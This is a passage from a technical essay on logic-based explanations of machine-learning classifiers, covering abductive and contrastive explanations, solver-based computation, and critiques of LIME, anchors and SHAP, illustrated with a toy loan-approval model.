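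The loan officer can use the same reasoning to look for mistakes in the file. Suppose she is sure that this applicant meets the lender's rule. Her belief conflicts with the entry "no income", and also with the entries "no credit history" and "no collateral" taken together. These conflicts are the abductive explanations. There are two possible diagnoses: either the entries for income and credit history are wrong, or the entries for income and collateral are. These diagnoses are the contrastive explanations.

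### Relevant and necessary features

A feature is relevant to a decision if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation. Replacing "abductive" with "contrastive" gives an equivalent definition. Suppose a feature belonged to an abductive explanation but to no contrastive one. With that feature removed, the abductive explanation would still intersect every contrastive explanation, so it would not have been minimal.

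All three features are relevant to the refusal of (0,0,0). For an applicant who lacks only an income, (0,1,1), the only abductive explanation is {income}, so credit history and collateral are irrelevant to her refusal, although the model uses both for other applicants.

A feature is necessary if it occurs in every explanation, so which features are necessary depends on the kind of explanation. No feature is in both abductive explanations of (0,0,0), because no single change would reverse the refusal. But income is in both contrastive explanations, so she can't get the loan without changing it. For the applicant who lacks only an income, income is necessary for both kinds of explanation.

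A feature is either relevant or not, so relevance does not rank features. For the first applicant, income and collateral are both relevant, although income alone guarantees her refusal and collateral alone does not.

### Two routes to one definition

Two groups arrived at the definition of abductive explanations separately, Shih and colleagues in 2018 and Ignatiev and colleagues in early 2019.

Shih and colleagues began by compiling a classifier, which means translating it into a form that is easier to analyse. They used an ordered decision diagram, which resembles a decision tree that checks the features in a fixed order and merges branches that continue in the same way. One of their examples is a probabilistic classifier that uses three tests to detect pregnancy and outputs "yes" when the probability passes a threshold such as 90%. The diagram contains no probabilities but gives the same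 answer as the classifier for every combination of test results.

They then read the explanations off the diagram as prime implicants, an older idea from logic. An implicant of a formula is a list of conditions that together make the formula true, and it is prime if it stops being an implicant when any condition is dropped. The lender's model refuses an application when

(no income) or (no credit history and no collateral).

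The prime implicants of this formula are "no income" and "no credit history and no collateral". Both are true of the applicant with nothing, so both explain her refusal. Only "no income" is true of the applicant who lacks just an income.

In the university-admissions model, a candidate with all four favourable features has three such explanations, each enough for admission. The first is work experience and good grades. The other two combine a passed exam and first-time applicant status with either work experience or good grades. If a first-time applicant with work experience is rejected after failing the exam and having poor grades, the only explanation is the failed exam and poor grades together.

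The number and length of the explanations can grow quickly. Shih and colleagues also compiled a classifier that predicts a US congressman's party from 16 votes. Its prediction for one Republican had 30 abductive explanations, and even the shortest contained nine votes. They offer another kind of explanation that can be much shorter. If all his "no" votes stay as they were, three of his seven "yes" votes are enough to keep the prediction. This explanation is easier to read, but it no longer guarantees the prediction if the "no" votes change.

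Ignatiev and colleagues objected that a compiled model can become exponentially large. They described the original model with constraints instead, and used a solver to check whether any input matches this one on the features in X but gets a different prediction. If the solver proves that no such input exists, X is sufficient.

Marques-Silva, a co-author of that paper, confirms that the two definitions are equivalent, so the same object has several names. Shih and colleagues call it a PI-explanation, for "prime implicant", and Adnan Darwiche and Auguste Hirth called it a "sufficient reason" in 2020.

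Darwiche and Hirth also defined the complete reason for a decision, which joins all its sufficient reasons with "or". For the applicant with nothing, the complete reason is the whole refusal formula above. For the applicant who lacks only an income, it is just "no income". The complete reason for the first refusal can also be written as

(no income or no credit history) and (no income or no collateral).

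The applicant can avoid the refusal only by making one of the brackets false, which means changing both features in it. Each bracket is therefore a contrastive explanation, and rewriting the formula is another way to get from one kind of explanation to the other.

### One applicant, every possible input

An abductive explanation of one applicant's result must hold for every applicant with the features it lists. "No stable income" explains her refusal only because the model refuses all four kinds of applicant without a stable income. Marques-Silva calls such explanations "localized" to distinguish them from local explanations such as LIME's, which describe a model's behaviour near one input and may be wrong further away.

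Marques-Silva and Ignatiev illustrate the difference with a fictional bank that gives the same age and income ranges as its reason for approving one person and refusing another. This can't happen with abductive explanations, because if those ranges guaranteed a refusal, the bank could not have approved anyone within them.

The same explanation can be correct for several people who get the same decision. Arenas uses a loan model that approves an applicant with a stable income, a good credit history, low debt and collateral. The abductive explanations of her approval include {income, collateral} and {income, credit history, low debt}. The model also approves a second applicant, who is identical except that her debt is not low. Of those two explanations, only {income, collateral} explains both approvals.

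Contrastive explanations depend more on the individual, because every feature except the chosen ones keeps the value it has for that person. But they too cover every value the chosen features can have, however far from the person's own.

The drawback of covering every possible input is that some may never occur. Suppose everyone with collateral also has a good credit history. Then no real applicant without a good credit history could get the loan, so the letter's only reason, her credit history, would have been sufficient after all. Under the basic definition it is still insufficient, because an applicant with an income and collateral but no good credit history would get the loan, even though no such applicant exists. *Logic-Based Explainability* concedes that critics could object to unrealistic inputs, and mentions later versions that exclude them.

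### Is it really abduction?

Abduction usually means reasoning from an observation to something that would account for it, as when a doctor infers an infection from a fever. In logic, an abduction problem consists of a background theory, a list of hypotheses and an observation. An explanation is a set of these hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, implies the observation. Ignatiev and colleagues treated the model as the theory, the applicant's feature values as the hypotheses and the prediction as the observation.

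Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) object in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* that this misuses the term. These explanations fix features at exactly the values found in one sample, but abduction in general has no such restriction.

Létoffé and colleagues reply by writing out the abduction problem in full. The hypothesis hᵢ is that feature i has the applicant's value, and the observation is that the decision is the same as hers. Any set of these hypotheses is consistent with the model, because the applicant herself satisfies all of them. A set is therefore an explanation exactly when it implies the decision, which is the definition of a sufficient set. The name therefore seems technically correct, although the hypotheses are unusual for abduction because the lender already knows the applicant's values, whereas a doctor has to guess at the infection.

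The reply doesn't address the practical complaint that exact values give too little information when features are numbers. In Ignatiev and colleagues' own example, a model takes two whole numbers and predicts 1 unless both are zero or less. For the input (3, 2), the abductive explanations are "the first number is 3" and "the second number is 2", although any positive value for either number would also guarantee the prediction.

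*Logic-Based Explainability* describes a partial remedy called inflated explanations, which allow each feature a set of values instead of one. They still treat each feature separately, so they can't express a guarantee that depends on how a patient's age relates to her cholesterol level, for example. Labbaf and colleagues therefore define a space explanation as any formula that guarantees the class, including one that compares or adds features.

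Labbaf and colleagues tested space explanations on a neural network that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 features. On average, an abductive explanation fixed about eight features at the patient's exact values and left the other five free. A space explanation fixed no feature at its exact value, but it contained an average of 51 equations and inequalities. Removing the redundant ones reduced the average to about six, but increased the computing time from 0.04 seconds to about eight seconds. The researchers call space explanations more meaningful to users. This is plausible for a doctor who wants to know how age and cholesterol interact, but less so if she has to read 51 conditions. The loan applicant would gain nothing from a space explanation, because fixing a yes/no feature at "no" already covers everyone who isn't a "yes".

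## How are logical explanations computed, and for how large a model?

A person can find every explanation of the loan refusal by checking eight rows, but a larger model needs a solver. The solver looks for an input that matches the applicant on a chosen set of features but gets a different decision. If it proves that none exists, those features guarantee the refusal.

### Dropping one feature at a time

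To find an abductive explanation, Ignatiev and colleagues start with all the applicant's features fixed and free them one at a time. If the decision can now change, the program fixes that feature again. If not, the feature stays free. Whatever is still fixed at the end is the explanation. For the refusal of (0,0,0), testing income first gives these steps:

| Feature freed | Still fixed | Can the model approve? | Result |
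|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Credit history, collateral | No | Income stays free |
| Credit history | Collateral | Yes, (1,1,0) | Fix credit history again |
| Collateral | Credit history | Yes, (1,0,1) | Fix collateral again |

The explanation is {credit history, collateral}. In the reverse order, the program frees collateral and then credit history, because the model refuses everyone without a stable income. Income is then the only feature still fixed, so the program must keep it, and the explanation is {income}.

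Each run takes three solver calls, one per feature. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace this deletion algorithm to research on contradictory constraints in the early 1990s, and note that some researchers find it implicit in John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* of 1843. Other algorithms can need fewer calls, but in the worst case the number of calls still grows in proportion to the number of features.

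The resulting explanation is always minimal by inclusion, meaning that removing any feature from it would let the decision change. The program keeps a feature only if, with that feature free, the solver finds an input that gets a different decision. Later steps can only free more features, so this input remains possible.

This argument fails if the decision only has to stay the same with high probability, which some researchers allow in order to get shorter explanations. Suppose a probability of 60% is enough, all eight inputs are equally likely, and the applicant lacks only an income, (0,1,1). The deletion algorithm returns {income}, because freeing income first would lower the chance of refusal to 50%. But fixing no features gives a 62.5% chance of refusal, so fixing income is unnecessary. Fixing an extra feature can make the decision less certain, which Marques-Silva lists as one of the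 difficulties with probabilistic explanations.

### The smallest explanation, and all of them

Ignatiev and colleagues use a different procedure to find the smallest explanation, in which each failed guess narrows the search. With no features fixed, the solver might return the approved input (1,1,0). This differs from the refused applicant's input in income and credit history, so every explanation must include at least one of these features. Suppose the program tries {credit history} next and the solver returns (1,0,1). Every explanation must then also include income or collateral. The smallest set that meets both conditions is {income}, and the solver confirms that it is sufficient. In the worst case, the number of solver calls grows exponentially with the number of features.

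Programmers already had algorithms for finding conflicts like those in Reiter's theory of diagnosis. They call a minimal set of constraints that can't all hold together a minimal unsatisfiable subset. The conflicts in an applicant's file are her abductive explanations and the diagnoses are her contrastive ones, so explainers can reuse these algorithms, as Marques-Silva points out. One of them, MARCO, lists all the explanations of both kinds.

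MARCO-style programs rely on the duality between the two kinds of explanation. For the refusal, the program might first find the contrastive explanation {income, credit history}, so any later candidate must fix at least one of those features. It tries {income}, which is an abductive explanation, and then skips every other set containing income. It tries {credit history}, which fails and yields the contrastive explanation {income, collateral}. The only candidate left is {credit history, collateral}, which succeeds. No untested set can satisfy all the conditions, so the list is complete. For larger models the list can be too long to finish, but the program can stop at any point and return what it has found.

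### Writing a model as constraints

The single unit in the loan network, which replaces a negative result with zero, is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Ignatiev and colleagues encode such a unit with three extra variables:

2·x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

if z = 1 then y = 0, and if z = 0 then s = 0

Here y is the unit's output, s is how far the sum falls below zero, and z is 1 when the unit is off. For the refused applicant the sum is −2, so y = 0, s = 2 and z = 1. The lender approves when y is above zero.

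To test whether income can be dropped, the solver sets x2 and x3 to 0 and looks for a positive y. With those values s is zero, so 2·x1 − 2 would have to be positive, which is impossible because x1 is at most 1. Income can therefore be dropped. If only collateral is fixed, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 give y = 1, so credit history has to stay.

A larger network has one such z for every unit. With 20 units there are about a million combinations of on and off, and with 100 there are about 10³⁰. A mixed-integer linear programming solver, which handles linear constraints with some whole-number variables, usually rules out most combinations without trying them. The size of the network it can explain depends largely on how many it can rule out.

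Forests that decide by majority vote need only yes/no variables. The three-tree version of the loan model becomes

t1 = x1 AND x2; t2 = x1 AND x3; t3 = x1

together with a condition that the model approves if and only if at least two of t1, t2 and t3 are true. This is a suitable problem for a SAT solver, a program specialized in yes/no formulas. Boosted trees, such as XGBoost's, add up numbers instead of votes. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes an encoding of such models in linear arithmetic. Another approach uses a MaxSAT solver, which looks for the assignment that satisfies the most heavily weighted conditions. It can find the highest total score that another class could reach while the chosen features stay fixed. If that total is too low to win, the features guarantee the prediction.

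### Which models are hard to explain?

For some models, an explainer can test a set of features without searching through combinations. In a decision tree, it checks every path that leads to a different decision. The loan tree has two paths to approval. One requires a credit history and the other requires collateral, so fixing both features at "no" blocks both paths.

A classifier is monotonic if improving a feature never makes the decision worse. The loan model is monotonic, so the explainer can set the free features to their best values and run the model once. An applicant with no credit history or collateral is refused even with an income, so income can be dropped from the explanation. This method works regardless of the model's internal structure. A lender that could train its neural network to be monotonic in every feature could compute exact explanations with one run per feature.

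The table uses two terms from complexity theory. A problem takes polynomial time if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. Dᵖ is a class of problems that combine a "there is" question with a "there is none" question. Checking a proposed abductive explanation combines the two because no input may break the guarantee, but if any feature is removed, some input must break it. The hardest problems in the class are called Dᵖ-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for them.

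| Model | Complexity of an abductive explanation | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | Polynomial time | Fast |
| Naive Bayes (adds up separate evidence from each feature) | Polynomial time | Fast |
| Monotonic classifier | Polynomial time | Fast |
| Random forest | Dᵖ-complete to check | Feasible for large forests |
| ReLU neural network | Dᵖ-complete to check, with yes/no features | Slow beyond small networks |

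Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give the result for forests and only describe networks as hard, but the complexity class for networks follows from the one for forests. With yes/no features, a network can represent each path through a tree with one ReLU unit, which outputs 1 if the applicant follows that path and 0 otherwise, and it can count the votes with another unit. A network can therefore imitate any such forest without being much larger, so checking explanations for networks is at least as hard. It is no harder in terms of complexity class, because running the network once is enough to verify a counterexample.

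So worst-case complexity doesn't explain the difference between forests and networks in the last column. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that solvers explained large forests faster than the anchors method did, even though anchors come with no guarantee. The forests people train are evidently easier than the worst case, but solvers have had much less success with networks.

A model that is easy to read can also be hard to explain in this sense. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) notes that finding an abductive explanation is hard for decision lists, the kind of model CORELS produces. The last line of the list applies only to people no earlier rule covers, so an explanation of its prediction has to guarantee that none of those rules applies. If no two rules with different predictions overlap, and no rule has unnecessary conditions, a person can read the explanation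 off the rule that applied.

Finding the smallest explanation is computationally hard even for a single tree. A regulator might want to know whether any abductive explanation of a refusal includes gender. Checking this takes polynomial time for a tree, but it is generally harder than finding one explanation, because the program may have to search many explanations to show that none includes gender.

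### How large a network?

Ignatiev and colleagues' 2019 experiments used networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units. On twelve datasets with 9 to 32 features, a laptop took an average of 0.06 to 0.85 seconds to find an explanation, depending on the dataset. These explanations fixed about 60% of the features. The smallest possible explanations took much longer to find and only reduced this to about 53%. For three of the datasets, the program could not find one for every case within half an hour.

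Explanations for images took much longer to compute. For a network with 15 or 20 hidden units, trained to tell two handwritten digits apart, each explanation took about 53 seconds. Each image had 784 pixels, and the explanations kept about 500 of them on average. The program couldn't find a smallest explanation within an hour.

The order in which the program tested pixels also visibly changed the explanation. When it went from the top left corner to the bottom right, it discarded the top of the digit and kept the bottom. When it started with the pixels furthest from the centre, it kept a different set. Both explanations were correct, but Ignatiev and colleagues concede that the first may give people no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit.

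In 2026, Marques-Silva wrote that there had been "no observable improvements" in plain abductive explanations for neural networks since those experiments. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a large reduction in time, though for networks that are still small. Before calling the solver, the method tries a quick calculation that replaces each free feature with the range of values it can take, then works out a range for every unit in turn.

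With no credit history or collateral, and income anywhere between 0 and 1, the sum in the loan network lies between −2 and 0. The output is therefore zero, and the explainer can drop income without a solver. In larger networks the ranges are often too wide to settle the question. If one unit is highest when a feature is high and another is highest when it is low, the method allows for both maxima at once, although no input produces them together. Even ranges that are too wide can show that some units are always on or off, so the solver needs fewer on/off variables.

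Gomes and colleagues tested 14 networks, none with more than about 100 hidden units. The best result was on small images of digits, where the time per explanation for a network with six layers of 12 units fell by 89%, from about 19 seconds to two. For the largest network on the 784-pixel images, it fell from nearly eight minutes to about two.

The method was slower than the original on eight of the 14 networks: all four for the two datasets with the fewest features, and the smallest one or two for each of the other three datasets. Gomes and colleagues also report that solver time on the largest image network fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13 for 20 images. That seems too small to be a total, because ranges can show that a pixel is unnecessary but not that it is necessary, so the program should have to call the solver for every pixel it keeps. The overall times are more reliable and show real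 progress in speed, but exact explanations for large networks still seem out of reach, as Marques-Silva says.

### Explanations that hold only nearby

One way to explain larger networks is to weaken the guarantee. A distance-restricted explanation covers only inputs within a distance ε of the applicant's own. A set of features X is sufficient in this sense if

for every input x with distance(x, v) ≤ ε: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

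Researchers who study adversarial examples already have programs for a similar problem, which is to check whether any input within ε of a given one changes the prediction. If none does, the network is robust at that point. An explainer can run the deletion algorithm with a robustness checker in place of the usual solver, fixing the features in X for each check. This takes roughly one check per feature. *Logic-Based Explainability* reports that several recent papers used this approach to explain complex networks that were previously too large, but doesn't say how large those networks were.

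The restriction can remove most of what an applicant would want to know. Suppose distance is the number of features changed and ε is 1. No single change gets the refused applicant a loan, so the refusal is guaranteed without fixing any features, and her explanation is the empty set. With ε = 2, she gets both original explanations back. Someone has to choose ε, as with σ for LIME, although the guarantee within the chosen distance is exact.

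Unlike a plain abductive explanation, a restricted one can also apply to opposite decisions. "Age 40" could explain one person's approval and another's refusal if the two differ enough in other ways, because each guarantee covers only people similar to that person. The fictional bank could therefore again give the same reasons for both decisions. This may not matter much for images, where a small ε covers changes too slight to see, but it matters more for a loan, where the changes an applicant is considering are usually large.

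None of this work provides an abductive explanation of a large language model's output. *Logic-Based Explainability* mentions only initial applications to language processing. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists guaranteed explanations for language-processing models from 2021 and approximate ones for neural networks from 2023. A language model with billions of weights is far larger than the networks in the exact experiments and uses operations that the ReLU encoding doesn't cover. Someone would also have to define when two differently worded replies count as the same output.

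### Ranges instead of exact values

An inflated explanation can give each feature a range instead of an exact value, such as an income of €30,000. An earlier method widened the range in small steps and called the solver after each one, which took a long time. Larger steps could overshoot the limit and leave the range narrower than necessary.

The Onestep method in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) finds each limit directly. To extend a range upwards, it uses the solver to find the lowest value above the applicant's own that could change the decision, then sets the upper limit just below that value. It finds the lower limit the same way.

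Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least €40,000, and this applicant has the amounts above. Onestep starts with income. With savings at €20,000, income can fall to €20,000 without changing the approval. Savings then cannot fall at all, because someone with an income of €20,000 needs €20,000 in savings to be approved. The explanation is that income and savings are each at least €20,000.

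Their second method, Twostep, first widens each range only part of the way, which leaves room for the others, and then extends them all as far as possible. If the first step goes halfway, the explanation becomes an income of at least €22,500 and savings of at least €17,500. Which of the two explanations covers more people depends on who applies. Across 12 datasets, Rocha Filho and colleagues found that Twostep's explanations covered up to 72.6% more cases on average than Onestep's and took 55.65% longer to compute.

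Both methods need a solver that can handle the original model, so they don't help with larger networks. Each range also applies to one feature at a time, so neither explanation covers an applicant with €35,000 in income and €10,000 in savings, even though that applicant would also get the loan.

### When the explainer has a bug

A logical explanation is guaranteed to be correct only if the program that computes it is correct. Marques-Silva cites a 2025 case study in which Huang and colleagues found bugs in PyXAI, a publicly available logical explainer. A loan applicant could not notice such an error, and a loan officer might be less likely to look for one if told that the explanation is mathematically certain.

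When the deletion algorithm keeps a feature, it has an input that shows why, so an auditor can easily check that choice. For example, it kept credit history because the model approves (1,1,0), which the auditor can confirm by running the model once. It is harder to check that the algorithm was right to drop a feature, because it did so after the solver found that no counterexample exists. The auditor can try random inputs that match the explanation, and a single different decision would prove the explanation wrong. But even if every decision matches, an untested input could still be a counterexample, which is also why sampling can't guarantee an anchor.

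The stronger remedy is certification, in which the explainer produces a proof of its results that a separate, simpler program can check. Solvers for yes/no formulas have long produced such proofs. But a correct answer from the solver doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, because the constraints might not describe the model accurately. *Logic-Based Explainability* reports that the first work on certified explanations covered only monotonic classifiers. These are among the easiest models to explain exactly, and a lender with a more complex model still has to trust the explainer's code.

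## Can logic supply explanations that statistical methods cannot?

A solver can check explanations from any method. Researchers can take the features that LIME or the anchors method picks out, fix them at the applicant's values, and have the solver look for an input that shares those values but gets a different decision. The letter's explanation, which cited only the applicant's credit history, fails this check because an input with the same credit history can get a different decision.

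### Checking LIME and anchors with a solver

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) ran this check on boosted trees for five datasets. They explained every distinct case with both methods and called an explanation "optimistic" if the solver found an exception to it. They then repaired the faulty anchors and removed unnecessary features from the others, which turned all of them into abductive explanations.

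| Dataset (number of features) | LIME explanations with an exception | Anchors with an exception | Average features in an anchor | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (12) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending (9) | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism (15) | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (11) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit (21) | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

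One example is a small model that sorts animals into classes. It labelled a pit viper a reptile, and the anchors method's explanation was that the animal has no hair, teeth or fins and gives no milk. The same is true of a toad in the dataset, which the model labelled an amphibian. Hair and teeth were also not among the seven features the model used.

The percentages in the table are easy to misread because an explanation counts as optimistic even if it has only one exception among a billion inputs. This is somewhat unfair to anchors, which allow exceptions by design. It is less fair still to LIME, which gives features weights and doesn't present any set of them as sufficient. Ignatiev and colleagues got a set by having LIME return as many features as a known abductive explanation contained. They did not test SHAP.

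Counting the exceptions is more informative. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) trained small neural networks whose units output only −1 or 1, so they could write each network as a yes/no formula. A program then estimated how many inputs matched each anchor and how many of those got the same prediction. For 300 cases from each of three datasets, the anchors method reported an average precision of over 99%. These figures were generally too high, and they differed from the counts by an average of 13 percentage points on the lending data, 25 on the recidivism data and 34 on the income data. An anchor for an income prediction therefore held for roughly two-thirds of the matching inputs.

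Some of this gap may come from the choice of inputs. The count gives every combination of values the same weight, including combinations that no real person has, while the anchors method uses its own distribution of altered inputs. When Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs that kept at least half of the original's remaining values, the gap fell to 20 points on the income data and 8 on the lending data, but it was still 21 points on the recidivism data. A loan officer who reads "99% precision" as a fact about the model would be badly misled unless she knew which inputs the figure covered.

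Sampling can support a weaker claim. If an auditor draws 3,000 matching inputs at random and all of them get the same decision, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 inputs drawn this way would be an exception. That may be enough for the applicant, but the remaining doubt matters if the auditor is checking a rule that the model must never break, such as a ban on letting gender change a decision.

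A lender can also combine the two kinds of method, using a fast statistical method to propose an explanation and a solver to correct it. The repair procedure of Ignatiev and colleagues is the usual deletion algorithm, except that it tries to free the features outside the proposed explanation first. Starting from the letter's reason, {credit history}, it frees income, because the model refuses everyone who has neither a credit history nor collateral. It can't free collateral as well, because the model would then approve (1,0,1). It also has to keep credit history, so the corrected reason is {credit history, collateral}. For the boosted trees, checks averaged between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds and repairs between 0.12 and 8.26 seconds, depending on the dataset, but a large neural network would still be too hard for the solver.

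### When the deciding feature scores zero

The case against SHAP applies even when its scores are computed exactly, with no sampling error. Létoffé and colleagues give the example of a model with two features, each either 0 or 1. Its output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is −1/2 if feature 2 is 0 and 3/2 if feature 2 is 1.

For the input (1,1), the output is 1. Fixing feature 1 guarantees this output and fixing feature 2 doesn't, so {feature 1} is the only abductive explanation. With all four inputs equally likely, SHAP starts from these expected outputs:

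| Features fixed at 1 | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| Feature 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 |

Feature 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1 when it comes first and lowers it from 5/4 to 1 when it comes second. These changes of +1/4 and −1/4 average to zero, so feature 1 has a SHAP score of 0 even though it determines the output. Feature 2 raises the expected output by 1/2 when it comes first and changes nothing when it comes second, so its score is 1/4.

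Létoffé and colleagues call such scores misleading, by which they mean that a relevant feature gets a score of zero or an irrelevant one gets a nonzero score. The loan model shows the second, milder fault. For the applicant who lacks only an income, (0,1,1), credit history and collateral each have a SHAP score of +1/24, although neither is relevant to her refusal.

A defender of SHAP can accept this arithmetic. SHAP divides the difference between this output and the average output among the features, and feature 1 raises the expected output in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other. Dividing the difference this way doesn't require a feature's score to be zero exactly when the feature is logically irrelevant. Létoffé and colleagues, in calling the result misleading, assume that the reader wanted to know about guarantees.

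This reply works as a defence of the mathematics, but it is less convincing as a defence of how people use the scores, because many readers will take a zero to mean that the feature doesn't matter. The researchers who took Shapley values near zero to mean that entry requirements had no effect on a clinical trial made this kind of mistake.

SHAP scores can also be arbitrary when a model outputs categories, because SHAP averages numbers and someone has to choose a number for each category. Suppose the three outputs in the example are only codes for "refer to staff", "refuse" and "approve", and a programmer changes the code for "approve" from 3/2 to 5/2. The model makes the same decisions, but feature 1's score changes from 0 to −3/8. A lender can avoid this by explaining the probability of one category instead of a code.

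Létoffé and colleagues also describe models with continuous features and outputs in which the deciding feature scores zero, so the problem is not limited to small tables like this one. They prove that there are arbitrarily many misleading cases, but the proof doesn't show how often such cases arise in the models that lenders train.

### A score built on guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues think that the fault lies in the value SHAP gives to each coalition of features, not in Shapley's rule for dividing a total. They replace the expected output with

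v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the decision, and 0 otherwise.

A feature's corrected score is the share of orderings in which adding it completes a guarantee. Political scientists have long used similar calculations to measure voting power, where a party's score depends on how often its votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

For the refusal of (0,0,0), income completes the guarantee when it comes first or second, which happens in four of the six orderings. Credit history completes it only when it comes second, after collateral, and collateral only when it comes second, after credit history. Income therefore scores 2/3, and the other two features score 1/6 each. For the applicant who lacks only an income, income scores 1 and the other features score 0. In the two-feature example, feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. A corrected score is zero exactly when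 the feature is irrelevant, and changing the code for a category does not change the score.

But the corrected score ignores information that changes the probability of an outcome without making it certain. Knowing that an applicant has no credit history lowers her chance of approval from 37.5% to 25%, but the new rule gives {credit history} a value of 0, the same as knowing nothing. Like the SHAP score, the corrected score doesn't show that an income alone would not be enough for approval.

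A program called nuSHAP estimates corrected scores by sampling orderings. For complex models, it checks whether a set of features is sufficient using only a sample of inputs, because checking every input would take too long. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and a collection of handwritten digits. They gave nuSHAP the inputs that SHAP had sampled, so that any difference in the rankings would come from the scores.

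They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the features at the top of the two lists. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two programs' results, but the results in their table are more mixed. When they ranked SHAP's features by signed score, the average overlap was 0.00 on the digits and 0.21 or less on five of the tabular datasets. It was 0.53 on one small dataset, 0.70 on another and 0.84 on the iris flowers dataset. Random rankings of the iris data's four features would have an average overlap of 0.4 to 0.5, so the two programs agreed fairly well on that dataset.

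The rankings can differ a great deal, especially when there are many features. The difference doesn't show which ranking is better, because the two scores measure different things. The comparison would have been more useful if the researchers had also given people both rankings and tested what they could do with each.

### Do readable models explain themselves?

Rudin argued that an interpretable model supplies its own faithful explanation. Marques-Silva says proposals to use interpretable models have been "largely discredited", and part of the evidence comes from decision trees.

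Suppose the lender's tree tests credit history first, then income, then collateral if needed. It refuses (0,1,0) along the path "good credit history, no stable income". If the lender copies this path into a letter, the letter will list the applicant's good credit history among the reasons for her refusal. Her lack of stable income is enough by itself, as the abductive explanation {income} shows.

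Asking about income first, as the tree in the first section does, solves the problem for this refusal but not for every decision. That tree's path to approving (1,0,1) includes the missing credit history, even though income and collateral alone guarantee approval.

No tree for the loan rule can avoid this problem. A tree that avoided it would need one approval path that tests only income and credit history, and another that tests only income and collateral. An applicant with all three would fit both paths, but a tree sends each applicant down just one. In larger trees, the number of unnecessary features on a path can be arbitrarily large, according to *Logic-Based Explainability*.

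This is a good argument against treating a path as the shortest possible explanation. It doesn't show that the tree is unfaithful, because the path records exactly which tests the tree applied. A program can also remove the unnecessary features quickly, since decision trees are among the easiest models to explain in logic. The lender could keep the readable tree and use logic to write the letters, so "largely discredited" seems much too strong.

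The prototype networks that Rudin recommends for images have a different weakness. They add up many matches, but a person will usually look at only the strongest. Suppose a photograph scores 3 for a sparrow's head, 2 for a sparrow's throat, and 1.5 for each of three finch parts. The network picks the sparrow, 5 to 4.5. If each finch part scored 1.8 instead, the network would pick the finch, 5.4 to 5, but the two strongest matches would still be the sparrow's head and throat.

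Someone who saw only those two matches would get the same explanation for both predictions. A sufficient explanation would also have to include a limit on how strongly the photograph could resemble a finch. The complete list of scores distinguishes the two cases, so the problem comes from shortening it, which people have to do when a network compares a photograph with hundreds of parts.

### Inputs that cannot occur

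One drawback of the guarantee behind an abductive explanation is that it covers impossible inputs, which can make the explanation longer than necessary. Suppose the lender records a good credit history only for people with a stable income. The usual explanation for approving (1,1,0) is {income, credit history}, because the model would refuse someone with a good credit history but no stable income. But no such person exists, so {credit history} should be enough.

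One repair is to write down which inputs are possible, as a constraint C, and require that

for every input x that satisfies C: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

With the constraint "a good credit history implies a stable income", the explanation shrinks to {credit history}, but its guarantee holds only when the constraint does. If the lender inferred the constraint from past data and the next applicant has a good credit history but has just lost her job, she will match the explanation and the model will still refuse her.

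With constraints, an explanation can also include features that the model never uses. The simpler model approves everyone with a stable income and ignores everything else. Under the same constraint, {credit history} becomes an abductive explanation of an approval, because everyone with a good credit history has a stable income. A good credit history then guarantees approval for any applicant who satisfies the constraint, but the explanation would mislead an auditor who wanted to know which features the model uses.

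Another fix is to check only a sample of inputs, such as the training data. This changes "every input" in the definition to "every input in the sample". A computer can check this quickly without knowing the model's internal structure, so the method works for networks far too large for a solver. Létoffé and colleagues call such explanations rigorous, but they are guaranteed to hold only for inputs in the sample.

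If the lender's past data include nobody with an income and collateral but no credit history, every applicant in the sample without a credit history is refused. The set {credit history} then counts as an abductive explanation of the refusal of (0,0,0), even though this is the reason given in the misleading letter, which the method was meant to rule out. Marques-Silva acknowledges that sample-based explanations have drawbacks. They are still clearer than a precision estimate in one respect, because the lender can state exactly which inputs it checked.

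### Long explanations, and too many of them

Abductive explanations are often longer than anchors because they have to rule out every exception. On the German credit data, even the smallest possible ones averaged 6.3 features. Logic-Based Explainability concedes that some are much too large for a person to understand.

Probabilistic explanations, which tolerate some exceptions, are shorter. They require only that

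P( κ(x) = κ(v) | xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X ) ≥ δ

for some chosen probability δ. If all eight loan inputs are equally likely and δ is 75%, the letter's reason, {credit history}, becomes valid again, as it did for anchors at a low precision. The logical version can calculate the 75% exactly instead of estimating it, at least for some kinds of model, but someone still has to choose δ and decide how likely each input is.

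One decision may also have many explanations, and the lender can choose which to give. Suppose a model refuses everyone without a stable income and also everyone over 60. For a 65-year-old with no stable income, {income} and {age} are both abductive explanations. The lender could tell her only about income, and a solver would confirm that this reason guarantees the refusal. She would not know that the model would refuse her again even if she gained a stable income.

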